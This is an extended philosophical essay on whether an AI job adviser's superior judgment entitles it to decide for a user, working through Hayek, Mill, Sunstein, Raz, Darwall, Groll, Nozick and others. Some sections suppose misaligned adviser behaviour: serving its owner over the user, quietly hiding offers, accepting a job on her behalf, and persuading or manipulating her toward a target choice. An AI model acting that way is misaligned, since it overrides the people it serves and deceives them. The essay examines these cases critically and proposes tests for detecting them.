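In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning by pointing out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamer is sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities are open this week. Hayek thought such knowledge could not enter statistics, because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter to the decision. Society can therefore use this knowledge only by leaving the decision to the person who has it, or by deciding with that person's "active coöperation".

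AI weakens the claim about statistics most, because a language model can read one woman's letters without averaging them with anybody else's. The proviso about cooperation also suits an adviser. Joan can mention that her future manager interrupted everyone at the interview, and the adviser can take that into account. It can't use what she knows but never mentions, or what nobody knows yet, such as whether she would be any good at running a trench, which she could find out only by trying.

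Hayek relied so heavily on human ignorance to defend liberty that he seemed to give up every other argument for it. In *The Case for Freedom* (1960), he wrote that if people were omniscient there would be "little case for liberty". A 2017 post on the economics website Econlib calls this an overstatement, because a government that knew exactly what people wanted would still have no reason to give it to them. A company that sells advice would have no reason to do so either, even if it knew exactly what its customers wanted.

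Hayek's concession is also narrower than it sounds, because an adviser that is better than Joan at comparing job offers is still far from omniscient. He thought the difference between what the wisest and the most ignorant individuals know was insignificant compared with all the knowledge a civilisation uses. He also thought that people benefit from freedom mostly through what others do with it, and that a freedom only one person in a million uses may matter more to society than one everybody uses. This argument doesn't require Joan to be a good judge of her own interests.

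### Sunstein's choice engines

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote *Nudge*, thinks AI can correct people's mistakes without taking their choices away. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), he called Mill's claim more than plausible as a general rule, but said it had taken "a real battering" from research on human error.

Sunstein also discusses the economist B. Douglas Bernheim's attempt to limit the damage. Bernheim imagines Norma, who prefers apples to pears but picks a red box without realising that it holds a pear. If all mistakes were like Norma's, an adviser could correct people's means without ever questioning their ends. Sunstein objects that the judgments policymakers deal with are almost always at least partly about means. Even apples are hardly an ultimate goal. Joan's wish to go on the dig is similarly mixed. The adviser may know better if she wants to go because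 she expects the work to absorb her, but if she wants to have been an archaeologist, whatever it feels like, it is hard to see what the adviser could correct.

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, proposes *choice engines*, which take information about a person and their preferences and return a recommendation or a short list. For someone buying a car, a choice engine might rank three models as good, better and best. One of the main uses would be to counteract present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to later costs and benefits. Someone with this bias might refuse to pay $800 more for a car that would save them $8,000 over ten years.

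Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. They hardly changed their choices after a misstated fuel-economy figure was corrected. If the study is right, facts alone aren't always enough, and even Riley's version of Mill's argument has exceptions. But other studies Sunstein cites found buyers quite attentive to fuel costs, so it is unclear how common those exceptions are.

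An engine could also help only the people who need it. Calorie labels, by contrast, seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it.

In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that such engines can serve the liberalism of Mill and Hayek, because they correct missing information and bias while preserving freedom of choice. How much freedom they preserve depends on their design. In his retirement example, the gentlest engine offers employees a menu of plans, and another enrols them in a plan they can leave. A more paternalistic one asks whether they are sure and makes them click several times. The most paternalistic forbids every plan except the one it has picked, which plainly violates a decision right. Sunstein also defends freedom of choice as "only a presumption", which regulators might override if people were doing enough harm to their future selves.

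### Whether choosing forms the chooser

Brendan McCord replies in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that Sunstein leaves out half of Mill's argument, which is that mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". A woman who lets an engine pick her car may well get a better car. But if she lets it make every significant choice, she ends up like the Joan who took her adviser's instant verdicts for ten years. She can still reject the advice, but she may no longer have the judgment to know when she should.

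McCord also objects that the engine needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. If Joan accepts a smaller pension for longer holidays, she might be showing present bias or might just care more about holidays. Sunstein accepts that diagnosing present bias rests on a philosophical judgment that Joan at 70 is the same person as Joan now and that neglecting her is an error. If an engine classifies such choices for Joan year after year, she may end up judging its advice by a standard she got from it.

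The argument from practice doesn't require Joan to choose well, so it still holds when an adviser would choose better. But it applies more to some decisions than others, because practice improves judgment mainly when the same kind of choice comes up again and the person finds out how the last one went. Joan decides whom to trust at work, how to spend her evenings and whether to put up with a bad manager often enough to learn from the results. She might pick a pension fund three times in her life and learn at 67 how those choices turned out. Picking one without advice would probably cost her money and teach her very little, and she could spend the time on choices that would teach her more.

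How Joan uses the advice also matters. Mill criticized people who follow custom merely because it is custom, but he thought it sensible to learn from other people's experience, provided that each person works out which parts of it apply to them. Suppose Joan, unlike McCord's car buyer, asks why the adviser recommends the office job and disputes two of its reasons. If she then takes the job, she has exercised her judgment about as much as she would have alone, and perhaps more.

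McCord could reply that Joan won't lose her judgment by delegating any single choice. If a developer checks separately whether delegating each decision would do noticeable harm, the answer will nearly always be no, and Joan could end up deciding nothing. That seems right, and Mill also thought people exercise these powers in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. So the developer should look at everything Joan delegates over a year. She needs to keep enough of the choices she can learn from, but it may not matter much which ones.

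This doesn't explain why Joan needs the skill. If the adviser is always available and always on her side, she could do very well without the skill. One answer is that good judgment is worth having for its own sake, but that is a claim about the value of autonomy, which practice alone can't establish. The other answer is that she needs the skill because the adviser may not always be on her side.

### A captured adviser

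Mill said his most cogent reason for limiting government was the danger of adding to its power, and he thought more efficient administration would make the danger worse. More capable advisers pose a similar danger. Sunstein warns of retirement engines that serve the plan's provider, for example by enrolling workers in funds with high fees. Joan's adviser might likewise recommend whichever employer pays its owner the most per recruit, and it could exploit her biases using the same knowledge that lets it correct them.

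To see how much this matters, let *V* be what Joan gains from a good choice, and count a bad one as zero. With the earlier accuracy figures of 60% and 90%, she can expect 0.6*V* if she chooses alone and 0.9*V* if she follows an honest adviser. Suppose a captured adviser steers her into a job that costs her 2*V*, perhaps through a contract she can't easily leave, and that she can't tell the two advisers apart. If the chance of capture is *p*, following the advice is worth

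0.9*V* × (1 − *p*) − 2*V* × *p* = 0.9*V* − 2.9*pV*.

That exceeds 0.6*V* only when *p* is below 0.3/2.9, or about 10%. So an adviser that makes a quarter as many mistakes as Joan would still not be worth following blindly if there were a one-in-eight chance that it worked for somebody else.

The limit depends on the size of the loss. Joan could tolerate a one-in-three chance of captured advice if it merely got her the worse of her two jobs, but only about a 5% chance if it made her lose 5*V*. The limit also depends on her own judgment. If she recognised captured advice half the time and then chose for herself, the limit in the original example would rise from 10% to about 19%. Good judgment is therefore useful to her even when the adviser's is usually better.

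Joan would struggle to estimate *p* from the adviser's record, because an adviser could give excellent advice on nearly everything, score 90% in an evaluation, and betray her only on the few decisions that somebody will pay to influence.

### How disuse flatters the adviser

Now suppose that after years of following the adviser, Joan's own accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. The adviser's measured advantage grows from 30 percentage points to 40, but only because she has become worse at choosing without it. The adviser is no better than it was, and an honest one still gets her 0.9*V*, so nobody has gained anything.

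The break-even chance of capture has also risen, from about 10% to 0.4/2.9, or about 14%. Suppose the actual chance is 12%, which makes following the adviser worth about 0.55*V*. When Joan was right 60% of the time, she should have ignored the adviser, since she could expect 0.6*V* on her own. Now she can expect only 0.5*V* alone, so she should follow it, although she is worse off than if she had never used it.

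McCord calls this a ratchet, because the more Joan defers, the stronger her reason to defer becomes. The fall to 50% is invented, and the studies of skill loss that McCord cites concern schoolwork and programming, which may be poor guides to choosing a job. But the example shows that the gap between adviser and user can grow because the user gets worse, so a developer shouldn't treat a growing gap as a sign of success. To find out why it grew, the developer would have to test users without the adviser and compare their scores with earlier ones.

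### The same mistake in a million lives

If a million people choose jobs on their own with 60% accuracy, and their mistakes are independent, about 400,000 of them choose badly. If they all follow one adviser with 90% accuracy, only 100,000 do on average. But the adviser's mistakes might have a common cause, such as a wrong forecast that a booming industry will keep hiring. In the extreme case, there is a 90% chance that everyone chooses well and a 10% chance that everyone chooses badly.

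The expected number of bad choices is still 100,000, far better than 400,000, so shared error alone isn't enough reason to reject the adviser. Shared error matters when the harm grows faster than the number of people affected. A thousand people who lose their jobs in a dying industry can probably find other work, but a million would be competing for the same vacancies. Shared errors may also take longer to discover, because no large group chose differently and did better.

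People's mistakes aren't independent either. People follow fashions in careers, and if Sunstein is right about present bias, many of them make the same mistake about the future. But he also warns that AI may have biases nobody has yet named. Several independently built advisers would reduce the risk of shared error, perhaps more than leaving people to choose unaided would. That would work only if the advisers differed, which is doubtful if their developers train them on much the same data. Users who sometimes overrule their advisers would add some variety in any case.

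### Trying other ways to live

Mill wanted people to live in different ways partly because people are different. He compared finding someone a life to finding them a coat, which won't fit unless a tailor makes it to measure or they have a whole warehouse to choose from. An AI that knew each person well could do the tailor's job, though digital twins that lean toward the average would do it poorly. So this reason for variety depends on nobody else knowing best.

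Mill's other reason was that people find out which ways of living are good by trying them. Hayek made a similar point by imagining a civilisation that acted only on its best existing knowledge. It would avoid every failure and come to a standstill, because people would have no occasion to learn anything new.

An AI adviser could cause this problem on a small scale. It can forecast satisfaction on digs only because people have gone on them. Suppose former diggers rate the work 6 on average, office workers rate theirs 7, and everyone takes an office job on the adviser's recommendation. If better funding then improves digs enough to rate an 8, nobody will be there to report it. The adviser's forecasts will still be accurate for every job people take, so an evaluator who compares forecasts with outcomes will find nothing wrong.

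A developer could have the adviser occasionally suggest digs to a few volunteers, which would probably catch the change in funding but would do less to discover new aims. Hayek pointed out that in a free society new goals start with a few people and sometimes spread to most people. A system that scores every job by satisfaction can't easily test a goal that nobody has set it up to measure. *Freedom, Experiments of Living, and the Knowledge Problem*, a review of Sunstein's book *On Liberalism*, argues that his support for experiments of living conflicts with a behavioral economics in which the state works out what is good for people.

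Joan herself may gain little from this. If she goes on the dig against good advice and has a miserable year, the next person who asks the adviser about digs benefits most. That gives other people a reason to let her go, but it gives her little reason to want to go.

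## Deciding whether better judgment gives a right to decide

Suppose that auditors have ruled out a captured adviser, that Joan gets plenty of practice on other decisions, and that enough people still go on digs to keep the forecasts up to date. The adviser is right about jobs 90% of the time and Joan 60%. Even if it knows better than she does which job is in her interests, it doesn't follow that it may accept the office job for her. That conclusion is about her right to decide, so it needs a further premise.

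### Raz's service conception of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers one in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), which asks how anybody can have a duty to submit their will and judgment to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that authorities earn their position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Two conditions must hold. The *normal justification thesis* requires that a person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not trying. The *independence condition* requires that complying with those reasons matters more, on the question at hand, than deciding for oneself. If both hold, the directive is binding, and Joan shouldn't weigh it alongside the pay and the commute, because it replaces her own weighing of them.

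The adviser comfortably meets the normal justification thesis, and every improvement makes the thesis easier to meet. The main complication is that Raz also requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a requirement that Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Joan could learn from a published test that the adviser is better at choosing jobs, but she becomes less able to check any single verdict as the adviser gets further ahead of her.

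So if Joan is to keep the decision, it must be because of the independence condition. Raz contrasts rules about which drugs are safe with a patient's decision whether to have a treatment. Experts can settle for everyone whether a drug is safe, since their ruling doesn't make anyone take it, but patients may well feel that the decision to have a treatment is theirs. By the same reasoning, an adviser might have authority over which trenches on the dig are safe to enter, but not over whether Joan goes.

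Raz gives several reasons why people should decide some things for themselves, and some protect Joan better than others. Parents let children make more and more of their own choices, even when the parents would choose better, because the children will often have nobody else to rely on later. That reason weakens if the adviser will always be there. Another reason is that some relationships depend on choice. In some cultures parents choose the spouse, but in others people can enter a marriage only by choosing it themselves. Joan may feel that way about archaeology. However, Raz ties this reason to a culture's customs, so it could lapse if most people came to let software choose their jobs. He also thinks that people are not wholly themselves if agents, automata or superiors make too many of their decisions. That reason applies however good the automata are, but it only limits how many decisions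 people hand over, so Joan can't use it to work out whether she must make this one herself.

Raz admits that the independence condition frames the moral problem of authority more than it solves it. He also holds that people value their own judgment chiefly because it helps them act on good reasons, and that they sensibly bypass it with alarm clocks and speed limiters. Someone who accepts these views could end up handing many decisions to AI advisers.

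Even a far better judge might not have authority over Joan's choice of job. Let *V* again be what she gains from the better job, and let *D* be what deciding for herself is worth to her. Following an adviser who is 90% accurate gains her 0.3*V*, so she should keep the decision if *D* is larger than that. An infallible adviser would gain her 0.4*V*, so if *D* is 0.5*V*, no adviser could be good enough to have authority over this choice. Higher stakes could change the answer, for instance if one employer were about to collapse and take her savings with it. A far better judge would notice such dangers more often. Raz also allows that some of these comparisons have no answer, in which case it is indeterminate whether the adviser's directive binds her.

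### What makes the expert boss

In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that people have authority because they have expertise. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians gives the example of the writer's sister-in-law, a dietitian. She knows better what the writer should eat, but that doesn't put her in charge of the writer's diet.

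In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best", when true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". That is a fair challenge to majority rule, where somebody has to decide for everyone and the experts are competing with the voters. But nobody has to decide about Joan's job for everyone, so she can give a better answer than either, which is that the job is hers.

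Part of Estlund's argument depends on people being able to dispute who the experts are. He thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, excluding those of the crazy or vicious. So even if the pope knew God's will directly, it wouldn't follow that he could use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. An AI's long public record might settle much of the dispute about who is better at forecasting satisfaction, though people would still disagree about what makes a job good. Estlund's other point, that knowing what should be done leaves open who should decide, holds however large the gap in judgment. But it shows only that the argument from better judgment to a right to decide is missing a premise. Estlund himself says in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate.

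Estlund even proposes a way to gain authority over someone without their agreement. If it would be morally wrong for you to refuse someone's authority, your refusal doesn't free you from it. For example, you might have to help clean a friend's garage under their direction because you owe them for a lot of recent help. But Estlund doesn't extend this to interference with people or their property. If you wrongly refuse to lend your car, your friend still may not take it. Joan's refusal to follow an excellent adviser is probably imprudent at worst, rather than morally wrong. Even if she owed it to her children to follow the advice, this argument could show at most that she ought to comply. It wouldn't permit the adviser to send the acceptance from her inbox, just as it wouldn't permit your friend to take your car.

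### Sovereignty, whatever the gap

Joel Feinberg, who distinguished the four meanings of "autonomy", explains in *Harm to Self* (1986) why the decision might belong to Joan. He compares a person to a sovereign state. A country's right to run its own affairs doesn't depend on running them well, and even a brief, well-meant invasion by a better-governed neighbor would violate it. Feinberg thinks competent adults have a similar right over matters that mainly concern themselves. Because he doesn't base this right on the person's own good, he doesn't weigh it against their good, and better judgment doesn't give anyone else a stronger claim to decide for them.

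The right to decide for oneself depends on competence, but only up to a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes basic autonomy as a status that most adults have and that protects them from unchecked paternalism. A person needs only to reach the threshold, however far above it others are. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has challenged this view by suggesting that, since people now restrict the liberty of those they consider incompetent, a cognitively enhanced majority could perhaps do the same to everyone else. An AI with better judgment than humans could use the same argument to restrict human liberty.

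The arrival of a cleverer AI doesn't seem to make Joan less able to decide for herself, as long as her decisions stay as hard as they are now. But if employers, knowing that everyone has an adviser, started issuing contracts that no unaided person could follow, Joan might not understand what she was signing. Even then, she would only need an adviser to explain the contract, not to sign it for her.

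### Respecting a will and promoting a good

Stephen Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, thinks paternalism is wrong mainly because it is disrespectful, and only secondarily because it risks error. Caring for someone means wanting what is good for her, while respecting her means recognising that she can demand to make her own choices. An adviser that overruled her and turned out to be right would have done what was good for her without respecting her. *Identity Threat* describes a similar case, in which Ursula could readily admit that Tina is better at choosing where Ursula should study without admitting that Tina is entitled to guide the choice.

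Darwall also uses this point against Raz, arguing in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that the benefit of following someone's directives is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that they have authority. If Joan ignores the adviser's verdict, she may be foolish, but she hasn't wronged the adviser and doesn't have to answer to it. Raz has replied to a related counterexample of Darwall's, and McBride suggests in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011) that the reply depends on two principles about knowledge.

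You can't always tell from an adviser's behavior whether it respects Joan in Darwall's sense. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, imagines two patients who need a feeding tube and refuse it. Bob is competent and thinks the operation isn't worth the risk. Carl is confused, doesn't grasp the risks and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. The person deciding for Carl might still decide against the tube, because forcing it on him would do more harm than good. Carl's wish is then *substantively decisive*, meaning that it is one fact about what is good for him and happens to outweigh the others. Bob's refusal is *structurally decisive*. It settles what his doctor may do and makes what is good for him irrelevant to her decision.

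If Bob's doctor said she had decided against the operation because he didn't want it, Bob would get the outcome he wanted but could still object that the decision wasn't hers to make. An AI could treat Joan the same way. It might let her go on the dig because it has calculated that overruling her would upset her and that choosing for herself adds to her wellbeing. It would then behave exactly like an adviser that respected her right to decide, until the pay gap between the two jobs grew or a new version found a gentler way to overrule her. A developer could test for this by raising the stakes for Joan alone across a series of cases and checking whether the system becomes less willing to accept her choice.

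Groll's account also covers choices that a person never hears about. In one example, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts for his own good. Ernest has never imagined that anyone might do this, so she isn't acting against his will, but Groll still counts it as paternalism. An adviser that quietly hides bad job offers from Joan is paternalistic in the same way.

Groll doesn't think a far better judge is an exception. In one of his examples, an employer, Eleanor, bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria for her employees' own good, although they all object. Another employer, Zella, introduces the same ban because her employees ask for it. Groll thinks only Eleanor does wrong, because she acts on the belief that competent people are failing to judge well. On this view, the adviser's better judgment can't excuse overruling Joan, because acting on that superiority makes the overruling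 disrespectful.

But Groll admits that he hasn't explained why it is wrong to intervene when a competent person is about to make a mistake and the other party really does know better. He calls this "a hard question" and says that answering it would take an account of what is valuable about autonomy. Feinberg and Darwall have a similar problem. The right they describe doesn't depend on Joan's accuracy, so it doesn't shrink as the adviser improves. But for the same reason, they have little to say to someone who doubts that she has such a right when much of her wellbeing is at stake. Raz can explain why deciding for herself matters, but his explanation allows other considerations to outweigh it sometimes.

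There is also some doubt about what respecting Joan's will requires. Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that it means respecting her preferences as well as her choices, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. If the adviser knows those preferences better than she does, it might claim to respect her will by overruling her choice. This is plausible when Joan clicks the wrong button, but much less so when she has heard the adviser's case and still says no, because a prediction of what she would say with better information isn't a decision she has made.

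### Believing the adviser and heeding it

Joan could accept everything the adviser says about the two jobs and still make the decision herself, so what she should believe is partly separate from who decides. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states a principle of epistemic deference, under which we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible because its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, like McCord, worry that people who leave judgments to AI will get worse at making their own.

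The principle of *epistemic heed* is an attempt to satisfy both sides. Under it, people should use their own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to what a superintelligence concludes. Joan would form her own view, look at the adviser's conclusion and reasons, and work out why the two views differ. She would take the adviser's better vantage point seriously and tend to follow its conclusion where its superiority was evident, but she would still make up her own mind.

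A defender of deference can object that Joan's effort is wasted, because heeding a correct answer doesn't make it any more correct. A defender of heed can reply that people who walk for their health aren't wasting effort just because a car would be faster. That is a good reply, but anyone who makes it is defending heed by the value of exercising judgment and gives up any claim that heed leads to better answers.

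Heeding the adviser without deferring to it may lead to better answers while Joan still knows things that the adviser doesn't. Once the adviser knows everything she does, the benefit mostly disappears. If their mistakes are independent and the adviser is right 90% of the time, she should believe herself over it only on the kinds of question where she is right more than 90% of the time. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, her threshold rises to 99%. As the gap in accuracy grows, someone who heeds the adviser purely for accuracy will agree with it almost every time, just like someone who defers.

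Today's systems aren't the perfect adviser that epistemic heed assumes. In the paper on epistemic deference, Lange argues that an AI's output should add to a user's other reasons, not replace them, partly because users often can't tell when the system is wrong.

### An adviser that must persuade

In a hundred job choices like Joan's, she and the adviser agree on the right job 54 times. They disagree 42 times, with only the adviser right in 36 of those cases and only Joan right in 6. Suppose the adviser can only give advice, and Joan accepts it in five out of every six disagreements, whether or not it is right. She then chooses the right job in 30 of the 36 cases where only the adviser is right, and in one of the 6 where only she is. That makes 85 good choices, up from 60 without an adviser. An adviser that could override her would raise the total to 90, but it would overrule her seven times,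 including once when she was right.

Advice alone has already secured 25 more good choices in a hundred, so the case for letting the adviser override Joan rests on the remaining five. If she could tell good reasons from bad ones even moderately well, overriding her might gain nothing. For example, if she accepted 33 of the 36 correct recommendations and only 3 of the 6 mistaken ones, she would make 90 good choices, as many as the adviser would make by overriding her. Someone who never listens would make fewer good choices, but that person has also refused most clearly.

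Persuasion can still be disrespectful. Groll allows Bob's doctor to try to change his mind, but if a system argues far better than Joan does, it could wear her down or frighten her into agreeing, which would effectively override her decision. The developer should require the system to give true reasons that she can examine, including the best case for the dig, and to stop arguing once she has decided. An evaluator could test how the system persuades people by having it sometimes argue for the worse job, in a trial whose participants have agreed to this in advance. If they accept bad recommendations as often as good ones, they are responding to something other than the quality of the reasons.

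The same distinction affects what the software can do. An adviser that must persuade Joan may draft her acceptance letter, but it needs her approval to send it, and it shows her even the offers it thinks she should ignore. But she can't demand its help with everything. On Groll's account, Bob can refuse an operation but can't always demand one, because the doctor may have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with Bob's good. Likewise, the adviser may refuse to invent qualifications for Joan's application, because that would deceive the employer.

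A developer might still want an exception for users who, like Carl, can't understand the decision. For Joan, the test would have to be whether she can understand the two offers and say what each would involve. It can't be whether a user chooses badly, because then, as Groll points out, nothing would distinguish Bob from Carl. Somebody other than the adviser should apply the test, since an adviser with far better judgment than Joan will find fault with many of her choices.

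## Weighing autonomy as a good in its own right

By the earlier comparison, Joan should make the decision about her job herself if doing so is worth more to her than 0.3*V*, where *V* is what she gains from the better job. That leaves open why deciding would have any value beyond the practice it gives her, the protection against a captured adviser and the benefits to other people, which are counted separately.

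People who say that autonomy matters in itself can mean three things. They may think it has *intrinsic* value, so that it is good whatever its effects, even when it doesn't make the person's life better. They may think it is a *constituent* of a good life, alongside goods such as friendship and knowledge. Or they may think it is a *condition* on other goods, which are fully a person's own only if she has chosen or adopted them.

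These claims would lead to different AI designs. If autonomy is valuable but not part of Joan's wellbeing, an AI built only to raise her wellbeing could ignore it. If autonomy is a constituent of her wellbeing, the AI would have to include it in the total. If autonomy is a condition, the AI would have to assign less value to every good it obtains for her without her involvement.

### Being the one who chooses

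Mill defends the constituent claim in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, titled "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". He imagines automatons in human form that build houses, try cases and even say prayers, and thinks replacing people with them would be a considerable loss. He grants that somebody might be guided along a good path without using any judgment, but asks what that person would be worth as a human being. He writes that a sensible person's own way of arranging their life is best, not in itself but "because it is his own mode". Unlike the argument in his fourth chapter, this one doesn't depend on Joan knowing best.

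This view also gives Joan little reason to make any particular choice herself. If what matters is being a person who thinks and chooses, she can be one while an adviser picks her pension fund, and perhaps while it picks her job.

Thomas Hurka's *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) offers an argument that applies to single choices, starting from the ideal of being an agent, someone who makes a difference to how things go. Suppose one woman becomes an archaeologist after choosing among ten careers, and another because no other career was open to her. Both have made themselves archaeologists, but only the first has also ruled out nine other careers, so she is responsible for more, whether or not she chose well. Ninety further options that she would never consider would make her responsible for still more, but it is hard to believe that they would make her life much better. Joan, who has two offers,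 would be responsible for turning down only one.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that something besides experience matters. It describes a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

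The experience machine is a weaker argument for autonomy than it looks, because someone who refuses it may want real friends or true beliefs and not care much who runs her life. Nozick's *result machine* is closer to an AI adviser. It produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced yourself, so Joan would get a real dig with real colleagues and real finds. Nozick was disturbed that all such machines live people's lives for them.

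Critics have asked whether people who refuse Nozick's experience machine are just attached to the life they know. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been put in such a machine by mistake and could leave. When he told them nothing good or bad about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. 87% stayed when real life meant a prison cell, and half stayed when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of people refused a version of Nozick's original machine. But 55% thought that a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine should choose the machine.

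These results weaken Nozick's argument but do not refute it. Attachment to the familiar should have kept De Brigard's students in the machine, yet over half of those who were told nothing about life outside it chose to leave. That is hard to explain if people care only about pleasant experience.

But the same suspicion applies to autonomy. People who have always chosen their own jobs may value doing so mainly because they are used to it. A researcher could copy De Brigard's method by asking people to imagine that an excellent adviser had picked every job they ever had, and that they could now choose for themselves, with somewhat worse results. If few wanted to, that would suggest that much of the resistance to handing over decisions is habit.

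### Goods that have to be one's own

Raz's account of authority left room for decisions people should make themselves, and he says more about why in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thinks a person's wellbeing depends largely on succeeding at worthwhile pursuits she has willingly embraced. If Joan excels on the dig but never comes to care about archaeology, her success adds little to her wellbeing.

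But people can embrace what they didn't choose, as many do with a family trade or an arranged marriage. An adviser could pick the office for Joan, and she might embrace it. Raz's further ideal, that people be part authors of their own lives, does require choice. He also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of something good, so he rejects the claim that it has value whatever it brings. Joan's choices meet his condition even when she makes a mistake, since both of her jobs are worth doing and her mistakes are choices of the less good one.

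David Enoch's *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023) adopts Raz's image of a person as part author of her own life and divides this ideal into *non-alienation*, which means that her life fits her deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which means that she has the final say. In Enoch's example, a man on a diet that matters to him gives in to a dessert. He has the final say, but eating it conflicts with his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, the man's life fits his commitments better, but he loses the final say.

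Enoch thinks full autonomy also needs a link between being able to choose otherwise and acting in line with one's commitments. He imagines keeping kosher, being tempted by bacon in a cafeteria, and passing it over only because the owner has put it below eye level. He could have taken the bacon, and leaving it fits his commitments, but the owner's placement explains much of why he left it. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke.

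The distinction helps in judging how an adviser affects Joan's autonomy. If the adviser accepts the dig for her because archaeology matters to her, it serves non-alienation but not sovereignty. If it lists the dig first and she clicks on it without thinking, she has both but lacks the link between them. If it explains the two jobs and she picks the dig for reasons she can give, she has all three. Enoch allows that someone who decides partly on expert advice can decide autonomously. Better advice therefore need not reduce autonomy, but an adviser that quietly settles things for people may reduce it even if it never overrules them.

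### Whether another mind could make your decisions

Vladimir Nesov's *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* (2024) defends a stronger claim, that nothing else, however capable, can make decisions that are yours. The laws of physics govern every movement of Joan's body, and she still decides what she does. A perfect prediction of her choice wouldn't change that. Nesov compares a person to a program's source code, which still determines what the program does after a compiler has turned it into unrecognisable machine code. If an AI showed Joan a formal proof that she would take the office job, she could still choose the dig, which would make the proof wrong.

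Several commenters replied that an AI doesn't need to make Joan's decision if it can control what leads up to it. The AI could work backwards from a target choice to the words that would make her choose it. One commenter compared this to boiling a kettle, where whoever lights the gas controls whether the water boils, though nobody controls the individual molecules. Nesov answers that manipulation on that scale replaces Joan with something else, so the resulting choice isn't hers. This answer keeps the claim true only by declaring that a manipulated Joan is no longer Joan, and Nesov admits that it does little to keep her safe. It may help in stating what an AI should be required to preserve.

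In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov tries to define a legitimate decision. Joan's legitimate decision is what she decides across all the possible histories of her life in which nobody rewrites or manipulates her, taken together. Too much help from a superintelligence would spoil the result. Nesov allows that an AI might act on such decisions without her knowledge, which seems to give up much of what made the original argument attractive. The actual Joan, with two offers in her inbox, would find that the AI had accepted one for her based on decisions from lives she never led.

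There is still a limit on what a better adviser can provide. It can become more reliable at finding Joan the right job, but if it chooses the job for her, she won't have chosen it herself. The fact that only Joan can make her own choices doesn't show that making them is valuable, since the same is true of trivial acts like sneezing.

### The case against

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that leaving people to their choices often defeats their own aims. Most smokers want long, healthy lives but keep smoking because they make predictable errors in weighing the future. Conly would ban cigarettes. She sees little respect in standing by while people fail at what they themselves care about. Her bans would have to meet four conditions: the activity conflicts with people's long-term ends, the ban works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure would be more efficient.

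In Enoch's terms, Conly is like the son who takes away the dessert. She gives up sovereignty, one half of autonomy, to promote non-alienation, the other half. Her conditions also protect many of Joan's choices. If being an archaeologist is one of Joan's ends, it is hard to show that the dig conflicts with her ends. And if advice would already prevent most of her mistakes, forcing her would be hard to justify as the most efficient remedy. Conly's argument is much stronger about pensions, where people largely agree on the aim. There a defender of autonomy has to claim that having the final say is worth having somewhat less money in old age.

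A welfarist, who thinks only wellbeing matters, can go further and say that autonomy is valuable only because it lets people suit their tastes, enjoy feeling in control, learn, and escape abuse. Enoch replies that people remain uneasy about nudges even when they assume that the person doing the nudging knows better and that there is no abuse. They remain uneasy even about nudging someone who admits that the salad is better for him than the fries and that he lacks the willpower to choose it.

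The welfarist can answer that nobody manages to assume these things away. People formed their attitudes in a world where those who took over other people's decisions were often ignorant or self-serving, and stipulating otherwise in a thought experiment doesn't undo that. This is a serious objection, and no single example could refute it. But the same argument would apply to pleasure and friendship, since people also formed their views about those in a world where they had useful effects, and welfarists don't usually conclude that pleasure is valuable only for its effects.

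### What people pay to keep a decision

Economists have tried to measure how much people value keeping control. This is difficult because people usually have good practical reasons to choose for themselves, and experimenters have to remove those reasons before they can attribute any remaining value to control itself.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, paired principals with agents. Principals could keep control of a risky project or delegate it to the agent, and they stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent before delegating. At that minimum, they should have been indifferent between the two options, each of which amounted to a lottery over money for both people. The researchers later asked principals how much each lottery was worth to them when no decision came with it. They valued the delegation lottery about 17% more on average,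 which means they had been willing to accept a worse gamble to stay in charge.

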